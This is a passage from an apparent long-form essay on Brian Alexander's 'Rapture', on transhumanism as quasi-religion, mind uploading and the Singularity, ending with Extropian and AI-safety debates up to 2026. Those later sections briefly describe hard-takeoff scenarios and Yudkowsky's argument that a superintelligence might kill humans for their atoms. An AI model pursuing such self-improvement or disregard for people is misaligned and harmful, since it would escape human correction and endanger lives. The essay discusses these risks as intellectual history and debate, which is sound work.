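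Scholars still have not settled the question. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász (2026) contrast the historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, who calls transhumanism a "secular faith", with Boris Rähme, who calls it an ideology because most of it involves nothing supernatural. They think both neglect what transhumanists feel. They borrow a definition from the psychologist William James, who looked for religion in a person's own experience of whatever they consider divine. One of their examples is a Mormon transhumanist who had complications in childbirth and felt gratitude and even love for the machines that saved her son. This is a good example of religious experience, but she was already a Mormon, and according to More, the vast majority of transhumanists don't identify with any religion.

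Much therefore depends on the definition:

| If a religion is | Do bio-utopians have one? |
| --- | --- |
| A passion that dominates someone's life | Many do, but on this test so do many sports fans (Hopkins). |
| Belief in a God who rules the universe | No. Individuals may believe in God, but nothing in transhumanism requires it (Hopkins). |
| An answer to the meaning of life | No. Even a posthuman could sit around bored (Hopkins). |
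| A relation to something sacred | Some do, if they use technology to seek God (Hopkins). |
| A belief that eases the fear of death | Yes, if they expect technology to save them from dying (Turner). |
| A personal experience of the divine | At least a few do (Horváth and Lovász). |

Alexander's comparison holds up best if a religion is defined as a belief that eases the fear of death. But that definition is broad, because having children or writing a book that might outlast you can ease the fear too. He could more easily have defended the claim that, for some of its admirers, biotechnology had become a substitute for religion.

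At least one transhumanist wanted an actual transhumanist religion. *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion* (Jordan, 2006) discusses how people might design such religions and what would constrain the design. This would be an odd project if transhumanism were already a religion.

### Sympathetic, fair or mocking?

Reviewers mostly liked *Rapture* but disagreed about which side Alexander took. Publishers Weekly found him "sympathetic to his subjects" and praised him for working in "shades of gray". Dvorsky thought Alexander was fair, sometimes supportive and sometimes critical, and was pleased that he didn't sneer at the Extropians from "the cynical cheap seats". The life-extension advocates at Fight Aging! had been recommending the book for some time before Dvorsky reviewed it.

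Marvin Olasky, reviewing six books at once in WORLD, read *Rapture* as an amusing tour of the excesses of an industry with its share of con men. He grouped it with the books that questioned the "rationality and honesty" of the new gospel. Marie D. Jones, reviewing it for the website Curled Up With a Good Book, thought the opponents got a hearing, and she finished "more amused than excited" about the possibilities.

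These readings are more compatible than they seem. Wilmut says that Alexander found the progress of these technologies disappointing, while *Library Journal*, as quoted in the biographical entry, noted his "obvious fascination" with the subject. If Alexander enjoyed the people but doubted their promises, Dvorsky could feel respected and Olasky could still find plenty of sceptical passages to quote. Olasky was also defending his own religion, so he considered a "biotech religion" false from the start.

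### Heard, O'Connell and Becker

Alexander wasn't the first journalist to group the Extropians with believers. *Wired* editor Alex Heard did so in *Apocalypse Pretty Soon* (1999), a book about American subcultures at the end of the millennium. In *Fwd*, McFadzean (1999) forwarded a message in which Heard told the Extropians that More and Vita-More "play prominently" in his chapter on immortality. The message also advertised chapters on Christian prophecy, UFOs and out-of-body travel.

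Heard could therefore compare the life-extension people with real end-time believers, including a Pentecostal cattle breeder in Mississippi who was trying to produce the perfect red heifer that the Bible requires as a sacrifice for a rebuilt Temple in Jerusalem. The word "rapture" obscures a difference between the two groups. Many of Heard's subjects were hopeful because they thought the world was getting worse, which meant that the end was near, whereas the life-extension people, as Williams points out in his review, were hopeful because they thought it was getting much better.

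By the time Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine* came out in 2017, after *Rapture* and Joel Garreau's *Radical Evolution*, the comparison with religion was stale. The Humanist's review, also titled *To Be a Machine*, calls the comparison "rather conventional" and says that many transhumanists already take it for granted. O'Connell also asked where the wish to overcome death comes from. He sympathised with the idea that human life is "a suboptimal system" and, as The New Atlantis recounts, collected the moments at which people had turned against death. Laura Deming, who later founded a fund for longevity research, realised as a child that her grandmother could no longer play with her. Zoltan Istvan, who ran for president in 2016 on a promise of immortality, had nearly stepped on a land mine in Vietnam. These stories resemble religious conversions, but many doctors could tell similar ones about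 why they went into medicine.

The New Atlantis also draws on O'Connell for a useful distinction. Religious believers look for an escape from human frailty outside nature, while transhumanists want to escape nature and remain inside it. The Humanist prefers O'Connell's comparison of transhumanists with the Gnostics, early Christians who despised the body. More denies that transhumanists loathe their bodies and calls the human body a "marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering". But the charge does fit some of them, such as Tim Cannon, who builds devices to implant in himself and told O'Connell that "all bodies are the wrong body".

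Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, is the harshest of the three. His *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks what he calls the religion of technological salvation, mainly targeting technology billionaires and the thinkers they fund. In an interview with Christopher Ketcham, reproduced in Kritik Bakış's *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025), he says the billionaires believe these ideas because the ideas excuse what they already want to do. He says the creed also gives them meaning, a heroic role and sometimes a community. Becker traces it to science fiction and Christian apocalyptic movements, partly through Teilhard, the Jesuit whose absence from *Rapture* Dvorsky regretted.

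A belief can be convenient and have Christian origins and still be true. Becker seems to know this, because he also argues from the science. In *More Everything Forever*, a review of Becker's book, Grossman thinks Becker's training helps him explain why Mars is too distant and too poisonous for people to settle soon.

Becker mainly adds the question of power to Alexander's account. Most of the entrepreneurs in *Rapture* had to persuade investors to pay for their hopes, while Becker writes about people rich enough to pay for their own. He objects that nobody elected them to choose everyone else's future.

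## Superintelligence, uploading and the Singularity

Artificial intelligence (AI) is central to the creed that Becker attacks, but it is hard to tell how much Alexander writes about it in *Rapture*. Publishers Weekly explains the rapture of the title as the moment when humans "can assert full control over their biology". The publisher's description of the paperback, reproduced by Blackwell's, promises the stories behind cloning, stem cells, miracle drugs and genetic engineering. Wilmut, in Times Higher Education, and Marie D. Jones list much the same subjects. None of the four mentions AI or the Singularity.

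This is weak evidence about the book itself. The publisher was selling a book with "biotech" in its title, Wilmut is a biologist, and a short review leaves out most of what a 300-page book contains. Dvorsky is harder to interpret, because he complained of "glaring omissions" but didn't include AI among them. Alexander may have covered it, or Dvorsky may not have expected it in a book about biotechnology.

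There are some hints that the subject comes up in *Rapture*. The "techno rapture" in Alexander's quotation from Benford echoes the Extropians' joke about a future that included uploading. *There and Back Again*, a scholarly article on uploading and the Singularity in science fiction, lists the book among its references, though possibly only as background.

Alexander also had ample opportunity to hear about these ideas. His *Wired* article covered Extro 4, where Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of the Singularity, gave a talk called "The Near and the Far". Extropy Institute lists a panel on superintelligence at that conference, but it lists the same panel, with the same four members, for 2001, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

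### Uploading

In 1995, in a Los Angeles flat, McClellan and a young Extropian called Jay Prime Positive discussed the body Jay wanted after uploading his mind to a computer. Jay expected to spend most of his time in "dataspace". For visits to the physical world he wanted several bodies, at least one of them female, as well as several copies of himself. More told McClellan that he liked his own body but expected people to want new ones, with their brains "replaced with something more effective".

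Carl Elliott, who reviewed *Rapture*, describes in *Humanity 2.0*, his account of a 2003 Yale seminar on transhumanism, how uploading was supposed to work. Machines that could work with single atoms would scan a person's brain, record the neural patterns responsible for their personality and re-create them on artificial hardware. The uploaded person could then live in a simulation, move into a new body, travel as a signal at the speed of light or become superintelligent through upgrades. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the basics in *Mind Children* (1988) and expected all this within 50 years.

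The plan assumes that a person is a pattern, and that whatever runs the pattern is that person. Merkle assumed something similar about his frozen brain, but his own repaired brain would wake up. Jay's wish for several copies is harder to defend, because the copies would all remember being Jay but would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. It is hard to say which of them Jay should expect to become. If the answer is none of them, he dies and leaves behind people very like him. An Extropian could reply that it is enough for someone to carry on his memories and projects, which may be true, but this is a weaker promise than not dying.

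Some of these people saw superintelligence and life extension as part of the same plan. At Yale, Robert Bradbury, who had spoken at Extro 4 on the future of medicine, told his audience that the new treatments would come too late for anyone already over 40. He recommended they look into cryonics, so that "benevolent, superintelligent descendants" could revive them. Elliott wondered whether the speakers meant any of this literally and decided that they did. James Hughes told him by email that transhumanists thought these technologies "quite real" but disagreed widely about when they would arrive.

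### The Singularity

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University. According to Williams, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to emerge between 2005 and 2030, through AI, closer links between people and computers, or biology. The new minds would build cleverer minds in less time, which would do the same, until ordinary people could no longer follow events. The name "Singularity" comes from physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, as density does in a black hole. Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the process, because advances in automation gave such an advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Williams thought many outcomes were possible and none was inevitable.

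In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More tried to sort out the different meanings people gave the word "Singularity". Some meant a point, often placed around 2035, beyond which nobody could make useful predictions. Others meant the scenario Moravec had described, in which machines reach human-level intelligence, become superintelligent almost immediately and leave humans behind, unless the machines are benevolent enough to upload them.

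Max More expected a third version, which he called a surge. Change would speed up without ever becoming infinite, and people would become posthuman in stages, some earlier than others. He thought this would happen no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century. He also thought it "fairly likely that we achieve superlongevity before super-intelligence", as one would expect from a movement that mixed with biologists.

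Kurzweil supported the surge with some simple mathematics. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *aW*  and  d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

where *a* and *b* are constants. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. An exponential curve becomes extremely steep but never reaches infinity, which is why it fits a surge better than an absolute limit. Kurzweil thought that real growth was even faster than this. By his figures, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was doubling every year by 2002.

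The second assumption is more doubtful. If the easy discoveries come first, the same computing power will add less and less knowledge, and growth will be slower than exponential.

More accepted that computers might have hardware as powerful as a human brain by about 2030, but he wasn't convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow at once. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s. Kurzweil replied that researchers were also working out how the brain operates. They had already modelled at least two dozen of its several hundred regions, he said, and he expected them to finish by 2029.

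Kurzweil repeated the forecast in November 2002, in his report on the cryonics conference where Michael West spoke. He wrote that three-dimensional molecular computing would provide the hardware for human-level AI "well before 2030". He added that machines would overtake people soon after matching them, partly because machines can share knowledge instantly. Alcor printed the report in its magazine, *Cryonics* (2002).

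More also used the word "rapture" in this sense before Alexander's book came out. In the 2002 exchange, he worried that people would treat the Singularity as salvation that others would bring them, and he warned against encouraging "a belief in a Future Rapture". Kurzweil suggested that perhaps humans long for salvation because they anticipate the Singularity, and that religions had hijacked the idea. But he agreed with More that waiting passively was dangerous.

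Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist active on the Extropians' mailing list, didn't think Kurzweil had taken that lesson to heart. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), a message to another list, he complained that Kurzweil only wanted to predict the Singularity and met any suggestion of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". That was probably too harsh, since Kurzweil had publicly argued for developing defences against dangerous technologies.

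### Extro 5

Extro 4's focus on biotech was unusual for an Extropian conference and could easily have misled newcomers about the group's interests. Moravec gave the keynote at the first conference in 1994, on "The Age of Robots". A 1997 panel that included Merkle debated whether AI would arrive gradually or as a Singularity.

Extro 5, held in San Jose from 15 to 17 June 2001, focused on computers again. Kurzweil's keynote was called "The Singularity Is Near". Several talks dealt with online privacy and identity, and biotechnology came up mainly in a panel on how to overcome its opponents. The sponsors included Kurzweil's website and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked.

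About 150 people attended Extro-5, according to *Live from Extro-5* in Reason, whose reporter sat on one of the panels. Kurzweil told them that by 2020 the computing power to emulate a human brain would cost about $1,000. He expected that by 2030 tiny machines in the bloodstream would scan living brains in detail and multiply human intelligence a million times or more, and that by 2040 the biological part of human thinking would hardly matter.

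The participants disagreed about how suddenly superintelligence would appear. In a "hard take-off", a single computer improves itself, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it very quickly goes far beyond human intelligence. In a "soft take-off", superintelligence emerges from many systems that people have built to enhance their own abilities, and it fits into existing society.

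The difference matters for safety because people could correct mistakes during a soft take-off, but a hard one might give them only one chance to get the machine's goals right. Yudkowsky and the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg were on the panel "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", which discussed software features that might make a machine friendly. Sandberg defined friendliness as actions that benefit humans and don't harm them. His definition leaves open who decides what counts as a benefit, a question at least as hard as writing the software.

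Kurzweil was arguing against Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, who was not present. In a widely read *Wired* article in 2000, the same year as Alexander's piece on the Extropians, Joy had urged humanity to give up biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics as too dangerous. Kurzweil answered that the good and the dangerous technologies "are the same ones", since a method for curing cancer could also produce a biological weapon. He preferred to build defences, as programmers had done against computer viruses. But people can improve their defences after a virus damages some computers, whereas the dangers Joy had in mind might leave nobody alive to do so.

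In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel names Moravec, Minsky, Drexler, Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* as the well-known figures behind the movement. Three of the five worked on intelligent machines and none was a biologist, which suggests that the movement leaned more towards AI than biology. Goertzel may have been quickest to notice people from his own field, but the keynote speakers also fit this pattern.

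### Joel Garreau's "Radical Evolution"

*Radical Evolution* (2005), by the *Washington Post* reporter Joel Garreau, covers many of the same topics as *Rapture* and puts computing at the centre. Garreau's interviewees included Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy. According to a review essay in The New Atlantis, he starts from "The Curve", the apparently exponential growth of information technology, which could speed up progress in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology.

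Garreau describes three scenarios for where the Curve leads. In "Heaven" these technologies give people life without limits, and in "Hell" they bring disaster. In "Prevail" technology isn't powerful enough to settle the future, so people can still choose what to develop. The reviewer objected that Hell comes about only when the technologies fail or get out of control, and that Garreau hardly considers whether their success might be hellish too.

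Garreau built his book around the Curve, a general force, and individual inventions matter less in it because another will soon follow. The people at the centre of *Rapture* ran companies, which could fail because a cell therapy caused tumours or a regulator refused approval. Alexander could therefore check more of his subject against results, while Garreau had a reason to expect many fields to change at once.

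Garreau had the advantage of writing later, but the material was already available in 2003. At the Yale seminar, held a few months before *Rapture* came out, Elliott heard the economist Robin Hanson discuss how mind uploading might upend the economy. He also heard Nick Bostrom list possible threats from enhancement technologies, including evolution into oblivion and invasion by extraterrestrials. Elliott was more troubled that neither the seminar nor the conference around it had a presentation on protecting people in medical experiments, even though a volunteer had already died in a gene therapy trial.

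### The view from 2026

By 2026 some people were using "singularity" to describe the present. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked in *Import AI 458* (2026) how to get his mind right "with living through the singularity". He described rival companies and countries developing AI at "breakneck speed", close to the competition Vinge predicted. Forecasters mostly anticipated AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test; the result was 40.7 per cent. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

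The Extropians predicted the speed of AI better than the order of events. Max More thought very long lives would probably come first, and Kurzweil expected biotechnology to mature about ten years before the revolution in AI and nanotechnology. Instead, AI has advanced rapidly while the maximum human lifespan hasn't increased. Kurzweil was also wrong about how AI would be built, because developers trained their models on enormous amounts of text without first understanding how the brain works.

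Part of today's debate about existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, grew out of these circles. Rudolf and Florence, in *Positive visions for AI*, trace the AI safety movement to Yudkowsky and others on the SL4 mailing list, who at first aimed for an explosion of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky later changed his mind, and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

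Yudkowsky debated More, Vita-More and Sandberg online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a transhumanist who sides with More, compares the event to an Extropian revival. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, simply because it had another use for their atoms. Because nobody can properly inspect how current models work, he wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. The others preferred several imperfect layers of protection. More said that failing to build advanced AI was also a risk, since ageing was killing everyone alive and AI might help to stop it.

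More had already set out this position in a 2023 essay on "existential opportunity". The futurist David Wood objected in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More seemed to offer only two choices, either stopping advanced AI or hurrying to get its benefits.

In a later post Wood addressed the argument that, because ageing kills around 100,000 people a day, each day's delay in building superintelligence means 100,000 more deaths. Aubrey de Grey had used the same figure at the Alcor conference in 2002. The argument assumes that only a superintelligence could cure ageing, and that it wouldn't kill the people it was supposed to save. Wood would rather cure ageing by extending existing biotechnology and AI, without building a superintelligence.
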